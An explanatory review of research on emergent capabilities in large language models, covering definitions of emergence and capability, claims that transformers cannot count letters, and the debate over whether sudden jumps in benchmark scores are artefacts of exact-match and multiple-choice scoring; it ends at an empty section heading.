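# Emergent capabilities in neural networks, and claims that a model cannot do something in principle

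## What do "emergent", "capability" and "cannot in principle" mean?

Emergent capabilities are abilities that a neural network gains through training without anyone programming them. Smaller networks of the same design often lack them. The best-known examples come from large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and in the process they learn to translate, write computer programs and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about how suddenly such abilities appear and whether anyone could have predicted them.

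Critics have argued since at least the 1960s that certain kinds of neural network cannot, in principle, do certain tasks. Some of these arguments are theorems, while others rest on philosophical reasoning or on tests that the models of the day failed. A reader can't tell which from the word "cannot" alone.

### The working parts

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, explains that an artificial neuron only multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on a threshold. A neural network consists of many of these neurons in layers, each layer feeding the next. The threshold step matters because it is non-linear. Havlík points out that if neurons only multiplied and added, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, so depth would bring no benefit.

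The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Large models have billions of them, and they start out random. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that programmers never enter facts such as "apples grow on trees". They instead write the training procedure, which adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes the desired output more likely.

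Training reduces a number called the loss, averaged over an enormous body of text. For a language model, the loss on one piece of text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that piece coming next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 1/100 gives about 4.6.

Those pieces of text are tokens. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into chunks, often fragments of words, and replaces each chunk with an ID number before the network receives it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which builds a list of the chunks that occur most often. The lists differ between companies. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok.

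Most current language models are transformers, whose layers use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in the text. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, describes how a model produces an answer step by step. The tokeniser converts the prompt into tokens. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, software appends it to the text so far, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run, from input to one output token, is a single pass. When a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, those steps form a chain of thought, and later passes take them as input. Boman adds that later passes work from the stored tokens, and that the letters on the user's screen are only a rendering of them.

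Scale is the size of a training run. Researchers measure it in parameters, data or computing operations (FLOP), which don't always increase together. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, has a quarter of the parameters of the older Gopher but used a similar amount of training computation. As scale grows, loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers have followed across more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks change less regularly. Researchers usually take those scores from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers.

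### Emergent in which sense?

The broadest sense of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems. The physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" describes the new regularities that appear in large collections of simple parts. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the standard example of fluids. A molecular description of water has to track the position and momentum of every particle, but fluid dynamics can predict the water's behaviour from bulk quantities alone, such as mass and pressure. CSET's examples are ant colonies and market prices. In this sense everything a neural network can do is emergent, because the behaviour of billions of parameters is hard to work out from the parameters one at a time, so the word can't be used to tell one ability from another.

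Other writers use "emergent" for anything a model learned without anyone designing it, which CSET describes as "discovered, not designed". Krakauer and colleagues list studies that apply the word to numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning because training had not explicitly targeted them. In this usage, an ability doesn't have to depend on model size or appear suddenly. The usage also encourages exaggeration. For example, CSET cites a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that said some AI systems were "teaching themselves" unexpected skills, though scientific definitions of emergence don't include self-teaching.

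Wei and colleagues gave "emergent" the meaning that now dominates language model research: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They took the idea from Anderson by way of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote of quantitative changes that bring about qualitative ones, and they supported it with charts in which accuracy stays near chance and then climbs. They noted that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it. CSET points out that their one-sentence definition is loose, because it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument relies on both.

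Krakauer and colleagues think all of this is insufficient. They argue that anyone claiming emergence has to identify a compressed description inside the system, meaning a small number of internal variables that predict the behaviour and make the finer details (here, individual weights and activations) unnecessary. In their view, a jump on a chart is not evidence that such a description exists. They compare it to a program that works only once somebody has written its last control loop. Its performance goes from nothing to perfect in one step, but nobody would call that emergence.

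They have another reason for looking inside the network. In physics, simple components following simple rules produce complex structure, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts every component to fit a vast quantity of structured human text. A striking ability in such a system may simply come from the training data.

Krakauer and colleagues find OthelloGPT the most suggestive case. Other researchers trained this small transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found a representation of the board inside it. But another study described the network's internals as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence that the board representation produces the moves to be weak.

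Havlík takes the opposite side. He argues that a network's ability to recognise cats belongs to no single neuron or layer. He also points out that changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the result as much as starting from entirely new random weights. He concludes that the abilities are emergent in the same full sense as those of natural complex systems. This sensitivity is real, but it concerns how hard the details of a network are to predict. It does not supply the compressed description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

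The same confusion turns up in less philosophical settings. OthelloGPT's board representation is emergent in the sense of "learned without design", but it has not been shown to be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because nobody compared small and large models. Similarly, if a study shows that a famous jump in arithmetic scores was really a gradual climb, researchers who use "emergent" for sudden arrival with scale lose an example, but those who use it for unprogrammed abilities do not. Readers can't tell from a headline calling "emergence" real or debunked which question the study addressed. The scale-based meaning is the one to assume when "emergent ability" is used without a definition.

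### What it takes to have a capability

The claim "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" leaves out most of what would make it true or false. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, goes through what is missing.

A claim about a capability has to specify the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its core mathematical function, which turns a list of tokens into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They treat the tokeniser, the rule for selecting tokens, the prompt and any content filter as background conditions. They admit that this boundary is a convention, but where it is drawn affects which capabilities the system has. If a perfect filter blocks every dangerous answer, the model can still produce one but the filtered product cannot. The claim also has to specify the task. "Adding two-digit numbers" has to become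 a set of particular questions with a rule for what counts as a right answer.

Even then, a simple tally of right and wrong answers can mislead. A program that emits tokens at random will sometimes be correct, and a model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without adding anything. A model may also fail with one prompt and succeed with another. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model from Google, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. McCoy and colleagues found that it was largely relying on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped when they wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

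Harding and Sharadin's definition covers all of these. A model can do a task if there are *some* background conditions under which, reliably and across many questions, it succeeds whenever it "tries". Trying in this sense involves no mental effort. A model "tries" to add when addition is the best explanation of its output. They propose a behavioural test for this, in which the output should change when the sum changes, such as from 23 to 24 in one of the numbers, but not when "+" is replaced with "plus". The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and measures the success rate among the rest.

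The definition has weaknesses, some of which Harding and Sharadin point out themselves. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish two tasks that always call for the same output. A model that almost never "tries" could also pass very easily, because hardly any of its outputs could count against it. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions.

The word "some" matters most for claims about limits, because one favourable set of conditions is enough to establish that a model can do a task, while establishing that it cannot requires ruling out every set. This is why CSET says that evaluations can generally show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Searching for favourable conditions, through better prompts, more attempts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. The software that supplies the tools, memory and prompts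 during a test is called the harness. Further training changes the parameters, though, so by Harding and Sharadin's criterion for what counts as the same model, it produces a new model, and any later success is the new model's.

To say that a system has a capability is to say that a specific version of it does a given task at a given success rate, under given conditions and with given resources. Two people who specify these differently can disagree about whether the same product can do something, and both can be right.

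### The five parts of an impossibility claim

An impossibility claim is a claim that no system in a given class can have a certain capability, however it is trained. Such a claim can be checked only if five things are specified.

1. The class of systems. "Gemma-2", "transformers" and "anything that learns from text" are very different classes, and evidence about a narrow one does not transfer to a wide one.
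2. The task and its range of inputs. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) is a good model of precision: its letter-counting test used 500 words sampled from a standard library and a letter drawn at random from the word itself. The right answer was therefore never zero, and the results do not cover letters that are absent from a word.
3. The resources: numerical precision, number of layers, length of the text, written intermediate steps, tools, training data.
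4. The standard of success, which might be a correct answer on every input, on 99 per cent of them, or merely more often than chance.
5. The ground on offer. It can be a theorem, a conjecture, the continuation of a trend, or a pile of failed tests.

The hardest part of defining "cannot in principle" is specifying the model's resources, such as numerical precision. Boman cites a proof by Pérez and colleagues that a certain kind of transformer can compute anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. He also cites a proof by Hahn that transformers of fixed depth have definite limits. Both can be correct, because Pérez and colleagues allowed numbers of unlimited precision and Hahn worked under different assumptions. Boman concludes that blanket statements about what transformers can compute are unhelpful unless they specify the resources.

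The phrase "however anyone trains them" also obscures the difference between expressivity and learnability. Expressivity is what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would ever find that setting. Learnability is whether training with a feasible amount of data and computation would find it. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, and they may still exist even if training is proven to miss them.

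### Four claims about counting letters

Until recently, language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Many people concluded that language models cannot count the letters in a word, a sentence that specifies none of the five parts. The claim has appeared in research papers too. *StringLLM* (2024) argues from tokenisation that the entire transformer architecture "cannot effectively analyze character-level information". Such a sentence could mean at least four different things.

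The narrowest claim concerns one model answering without written working. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) offers evidence for such claims, reporting that models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Refuting the claim for any one of them would take a prompt that gets that same model, still without working, to count reliably on words it has not memorised. The Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, usually "1", even when the word changed. This fails Harding and Sharadin's test for "trying", so these results are weaker evidence of inability than they appear. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces a failure on a related counting task to how information is routed inside the network, which is also a fact about particular trained models.

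A much wider claim is that no model that reads tokens can count letters, because the letters are gone before the network starts. Boman disposes of this with a short proof. When tokens join end to end to form a word, every letter of the word lies inside exactly one token, so the count for the word is the sum of the counts for its tokens. Take the split of "strawberry" that *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives as typical:

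r's in "strawberry" = r's in "st" + r's in "raw" + r's in "berry" = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3

A tokenizer's vocabulary is finite, so a table could list the letter counts of every token in it. A system that looks up each token in the table and adds the counts would count letters correctly, which refutes the claim that no system that reads tokens can do so.

Tokenisation may still make the task harder to learn. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of counting letters and locating them in words, found an average accuracy of 50.3 per cent across a varied set of models. Its introduction describes researchers as perplexed about how much of the difficulty comes from tokenisation. Boman proposes testing this by splitting the same word into tokens in different ways and comparing a model's error rates. A difference would show that the model is sensitive to how the word is split, but not that the split is the only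 cause of its errors. He had no results to report yet.

Correct answers need the same scrutiny. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models of November 2025 answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but small variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r, could still lead them to a wrong answer. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question. A correct "three" for "strawberry" is therefore poor evidence that a model counted the letters. The paper's evidence is a handful of screenshots chosen by the researchers, so it doesn't establish how often the models failed.

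Someone might instead mean that no single pass can count the letters in words of every length. Read literally, this is trivially true, because a single pass outputs one token from a finite vocabulary. It can therefore express only finitely many numbers, and a long enough string of r's will exceed them all. The claim becomes interesting when the answer is small, such as whether the number of r's is odd or even, and the text can grow without limit. Successful tests could not refute that version, however many there were, because they stop at some length. Refuting it would require a construction, meaning a description of the weights with a proof that they give the right answer at every length and at the stated numerical precision.

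*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) studies the related task of counting tokens and finds that success depends on how many numbers the network uses to represent each token (its embedding dimension). If this dimension is at least as large as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, a transformer can keep perfect counts. If it is smaller, the representations overlap and interfere, and exact counting needs weights so large that the method becomes numerically unstable and, in practice, unlearnable. In transformers trained from scratch, performance dropped at the predicted point. The claim "transformers can't count" is therefore false when the embedding dimension is large enough, and otherwise it is a claim about precision and training.

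The last candidate is that no system with tools can count letters. One working example refutes this, and it is easy to produce. The model writes a one-line program to count the letters, then reports the result. *StringLLM* tested models on string tasks that they solved by writing programs, then trained the models further and tested them again in the same way. With no change in architecture, Mistral-7B's score on random strings rose from 14 to 74 per cent, and its average over all the string sets rose by 57 points. Someone who demands a perfect score could still call 74 per cent a failure, but they could also try more training.

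A chain of thought falls between answering at once and using tools, and it helps only if the model uses it properly. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* describes a model that spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y letter by letter and then answered that the word had two r's.

### Guerzhoy's classification of sceptical arguments

Most claims of impossibility are about more than letters. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) asks what well-known arguments that language models will never produce human-level language would mean in the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. He sorts the arguments into five types.

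| Type | What the sceptic holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer could do the task at all | Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate nothing |
| Intractable | A computer could do it in theory, but the computation would be hopelessly long | Jerry Fodor's argument that human thought has to solve the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
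| Unlearnable | Suitable programs exist, but no feasible amount of data would lead a language model to one | Yann LeCun's argument that human-level language needs a model of the world, which language models lack |
| Not representable | No setting of the network's weights would do the task | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's proof that single-layer networks cannot compute certain functions |
| Category error | The task is not a computation in the first place | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that training on the form of language alone cannot yield meaning |

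Guerzhoy further divides the uncomputable and intractable types by whether the sceptic asserts the limit or only suspects it. The sceptic needs a proof to assert the limit, but much less support to conjecture that it may exist.

Guerzhoy's main finding is that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are about learnability, including some that sound much stronger. LeCun's argument is one example. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so some network could presumably contain a model of the world, but it is unclear whether training on text would produce one. The finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's own rules for reading the arguments, however. When a sceptic says that language models lack some mechanism, he treats this by default as a claim about learning, so he would misclassify a sceptic who meant that no weights could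 encode the mechanism.

He also finds that stating an argument precisely rarely brings it close to a proof. Cognitive science has no exact definition of human-level language that a theorem could use, and results about the hardest cases of a problem do not show how hard the typical cases are. In his view, the best-known attempt at a full proof, by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, shows something other than its headline claim.

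Counting letters follows the pattern that Guerzhoy describes. *StringLLM* attributes the difficulty to the architecture, which is a claim about what a network can represent, and Boman's sum refutes the argument about tokens behind that claim. The remaining question is whether ordinary training on text leads a model to store the letter counts of its many thousands of tokens and add them up correctly. That depends on the data, the training method and the size of the model, so training a model that spells better would not contradict any theorem.

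## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by the measure?

Most of the evidence that language models gain abilities suddenly is charts of test scores. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected the best-known examples, largely from results that other groups had already published. A year later three researchers at Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. The question matters partly because a family of models that gains useful abilities without warning might gain dangerous ones in the same way.

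### The charts of 2022

Each point on Wei and colleagues' charts is a separate trained model. The horizontal axis shows how much computation went into training it, and the vertical axis shows its score on one task. Most tasks used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the question to answer.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to mathematics, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP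 did substantially better.

Wei and colleagues also applied the word "emergent" to techniques that only help large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. The threshold was lower for training LaMDA models to write down intermediate results, which improved eight-digit addition in models with 40 million parameters or more.

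The difference between GPT-3 and LaMDA supports Wei and colleagues' caveat that the threshold is not a fixed property of the task. They also noted that training on written instructions had seemed to help only models of about 100 billion parameters, until another group got it to work with much smaller models of a different design. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a later example in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less training computation, because Meta had trained it on more text and filtered that text better.

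Wei and colleagues also suspected that the measures contributed to the jumps. They wrote that counting only perfect answers as correct can hide small improvements as they build up. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss was already improving among small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, partly because some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

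### How smooth progress can produce a steep curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical model. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

Since the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, it follows that

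p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This probability rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the marker gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model's score is approximately

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

The table shows the effect for answers of five and ten tokens. The last column gives the average number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer, which is 10 × (1 − p).

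| Chance p that each token is right | Fully correct answers, L = 5 | Fully correct answers, L = 10 | Wrong tokens per answer, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 32.8% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 59.9% | 0.5 |

If a model writes ten-token answers and each token has an independent probability p of being correct, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the share of perfect answers by about 11 percentage points. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large a change, increases it by 49 points. The share of perfect answers therefore rises mostly in the second step, although the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls more in the first, from 5 to 2, than in the second, from 2 to 0.5.

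The curve p^L has a steep stretch but no break. Schaeffer and colleagues name two further conditions that make it look as if it has one, a small test and a shortage of large models. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a well-known set of results for three-digit addition, in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent. If the answers are treated as three independent digits, the cube roots of these scores give the chance of getting each digit right, which is about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Those figures climb fairly steadily, but the results include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

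Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual rule gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a fail into a pass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case. If an underlying score z rises steadily with scale s, as in z = a log s + b, and the benchmark reports only whether z exceeds a pass mark, the reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point. This explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark averages over many, and the average will jump only if a large share of the questions cross the pass mark at about the same scale.

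Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors on different tokens are not independent, since a mistake in carrying, for instance, can spoil the next digit as well. Their more important assumption is that p rises smoothly on the particular task. The smooth curves researchers have measured describe the loss averaged over many kinds of text, and Du and colleagues point out that the loss on the answer to one kind of question is a different quantity. The average could fall smoothly while the probability of a correct sum stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. The formula shows that gradual progress could have produced the charts of 2022, but only measurements can show whether it did.

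### Re-marking the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more problems exactly right than chance would predict.

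Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Of its 39 preferred measures, only four showed any emergent abilities according to a list that Wei had annotated by hand. Two of them accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases: exact match, and the all-or-nothing rule for multiple-choice questions. The researchers argued that if the abilities had really arrived suddenly, they should have done so under any reasonable measure. This count would be more convincing if it came with the number of tasks that used each measure, because a measure used on more tasks will record more jumps of every kind. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by saying that BIG-Bench often marks the same task in several ways.

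"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's public outputs on multiple-choice tasks with apparent jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

In their last test, they deliberately tried to produce abrupt new abilities in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they invented a measure that counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and the same networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only if every character in a set was right.

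The image experiments establish that a measure can create a jump where none was visible before. The arithmetic result is weaker than it looks, because four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, are too few to tell a smooth rise from a steep one inside that gap. Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious in their list of limitations than in their title. They wrote that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

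### Disputes about the re-marking

Berti and colleagues think that even this claims too much. They redrew the arithmetic charts and found that the supposedly smooth lines are irregular for several answer lengths. They also object that the chart showing better-than-chance accuracy in small models has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look like another regular step. They ask whether this is still a significant jump. It is, but Schaeffer and colleagues' formula predicts such a rise. The logarithmic axis serves its purpose, which is to show that the small models were already improving.

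Their better objection is that token edit distance rewards answers that look right, even if the model is bad at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has made one error by this measure, the fewest a wrong answer can have, but it is off by 7,000.

Berti and colleagues also criticise the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used in a first pass through BIG-Bench, before turning to the hand-annotated list. The score is the difference between the best and worst results in a model family, divided by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, only scores above 100 counted as emergent, and they suggest that anything from 20 to 100 might reasonably count too. Their example is a family of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the emergence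 score is 85/10 = 8.5. This is far below even the range they propose, so the example is an argument against the score itself, which falls when a family makes visible progress before the leap. However, the hand-annotated count does not depend on the score, and it gave nearly the same result.

Berti and colleagues add that performance on some tasks, such as translating from French to English, jumped even under measures that give partial credit. The translation result used BLEU, a measure based on short runs of words that the output shares with a reference translation. Although BLEU gives partial credit, it fell steeply in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues when the error rate per token increased only slightly, so we can't tell from the translation result whether the jump was in the model's ability or produced by the measure.

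### Tipping points that remain under continuous measures

Du and colleagues offer better evidence against the sceptics, since they trained their own models and could therefore control the data. They trained three large models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved during training on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. They plotted each score against the loss the model had reached in training, instead of its size.

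A small model trained long enough to reach a given loss scored about as well as a large one with the same loss. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

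Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also started to improve only once the loss had passed the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this did not mean the models had become better at answering the questions. Suppose that each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always answers A with complete confidence gets a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets half that score, 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

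Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA charts. They had to guess that the charts divide the Brier score by the number of options. If that is right, only the largest LaMDA model beat the score for uninformed guessing. The smooth curve would then mostly reflect models becoming less confident in answers they didn't know.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a leap. Performance is flat and then, in their words, "gradually climbs". The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't transfer to other models, because loss depends on the tokeniser and the training text. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jumps on the MMLU exam to models learning the format of multiple-choice questions. A model might encode a fact for some time before it can select the letter of the correct answer. The mathematics problems are not multiple-choice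 and had the same tipping point, but Du and colleagues did not check those with a continuous measure.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 existing models using a variant of the Brier score based only on the correct option's share of the probability. With this measure, the apparent jump on Persian questions became a smooth rise, but the sharp increases on MMLU and arithmetic remained.

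Wu and Lo also found that performance was changing even where the average curve was flat. When they sorted the questions by difficulty, performance on the hard ones first got worse with scale and later improved. Performance on the easy ones improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed level. One hard question was about where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The small models gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four and favoured an answer that would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question and only later take account of the negation.

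Schaeffer, who also led the 2023 paper, has since found evidence that continuous measures do not always make performance predictable from scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual questions through each stage of marking, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer was closely correlated with training computation for about 90 per cent of the questions. That share fell to 40 per cent after they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the available options added up to 1. Switching from the rescaled probabilities to the Brier score made almost no difference.

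To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model has to give the correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.01 to 0.02, but raises that of a wrong option from 0.005 to 0.03. It predicts the correct text better, but does worse on the question because it now ranks the wrong option higher. This supports Du and colleagues' complaint that a smooth rise in the correct option's probability is little evidence of whether a model can pick it out. It also means that a continuous measure isn't good enough unless it tracks the ability in question.

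### Are the abilities just in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues disputed the claims of emergence on grounds other than the choice of measure. They noted that most of the charts come from few-shot prompting, so scores might rise because larger models are better at using the examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's group tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which requires memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Havlík quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the abilities "are not truly emergent" but result from in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge.

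A model that solves unscrambling puzzles after two examples may have a general skill of continuing patterns, which shows up on many tests at once, rather than a separate skill of unscrambling. Krakauer and colleagues mention this possibility as a reason to doubt that there are dozens of separate emergent abilities, since a predictable improvement in using examples could account for many of them.

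This doesn't mean that nothing emerged. Small models are bad at in-context learning and nobody programmed it, so how it arises is still a question. And being able to do a task when given two examples is enough to count as a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense. Berti and colleagues also doubt that Lu and colleagues' results still apply, because newer models such as OpenAI's o3 solve hard science questions. But those models had extensive further training, so their success doesn't show that Lu and colleagues were wrong about the models they tested.

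### When the steep curve is the one that matters

Even where p rises smoothly, as sceptics argue, users may find that an ability arrives abruptly. For many tasks, a nearly correct result has little value. A bank transfer with one wrong digit, for example, goes to the wrong account. For such tasks, exact match measures what people need, and the steep rise in its score is a real property of the task.

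The effect grows with the length of the task. If a job has 100 steps, any single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the job correctly 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. The gain is less than one percentage point when measured per step, but it makes the system usable for a company that couldn't have given it the job before.

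For other tasks, such as translation, a measure that gives partial credit is closer to what users want, because a draft with two errors is more useful than one with five. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's own judgements have thresholds of this kind.

A smooth curve under one measure and a steep curve under another can both accurately describe the same models, but they support different conclusions. If the underlying probability improves steadily while the final score is still zero, researchers can track it and might see the jump coming. They don't have that warning if the probability stays flat and then rises sharply.

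### What each side has established

The sceptics have shown that the shape of a test-score curve is not enough to establish a sudden change in a model. Their account explains much of the arithmetic evidence and the results on the Persian questions. Anyone who claims a jump now has to rule out the marking rule, the size of the test and the gaps between models as causes.

Recent experiments have found cases where progress isn't smooth even when the measure has no pass mark or exact-match rule. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small Pythia language models through training. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct next token, which is the p in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, stayed very low and then jumped between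 one saved copy of the model and the next. In simpler networks that they trained on artificial puzzles, the loss stayed level for long periods and dropped in steps.

These models are small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the main experiments use a single prompt for each task. Baherwani and colleagues chose single prompts because slightly different prompts begin to work at slightly different times, so an average over many prompts can rise more gradually than the result for any one of them. The jumps also occur during one training run, while the 2022 charts compare finished models of different sizes. Larger models did learn the tasks earlier on average, and more reliably, which connects the two kinds of result.

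Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues that comes closer to the original claim. Gu's group mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. They found sharp transitions as either model size or the share of biographies increased, and both kinds of transition remained when they measured loss. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that models differing only in their random starting point could split into clear successes and failures, even when measured by a continuous loss.

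In the largest survey, by contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the 12, according to Berti and colleagues. The models came from many developers, who used different data and training methods. Since thresholds shift with both, pooling the models would blur a jump that was sharp within each family. The survey is good evidence against the claim that model size alone determines when an ability appears, a claim Wei and colleagues never made, but weaker evidence about any one family.

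The defenders of emergence have therefore shown that some abilities appear abruptly under measures that cannot create the effect, but not that most of the jumps on the 2022 charts were of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches a similar conclusion and treats as open the question of which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Berti and colleagues write that for most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list, nobody has yet tested whether such a mechanism exists.

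## What changes inside a network when a capability appears?

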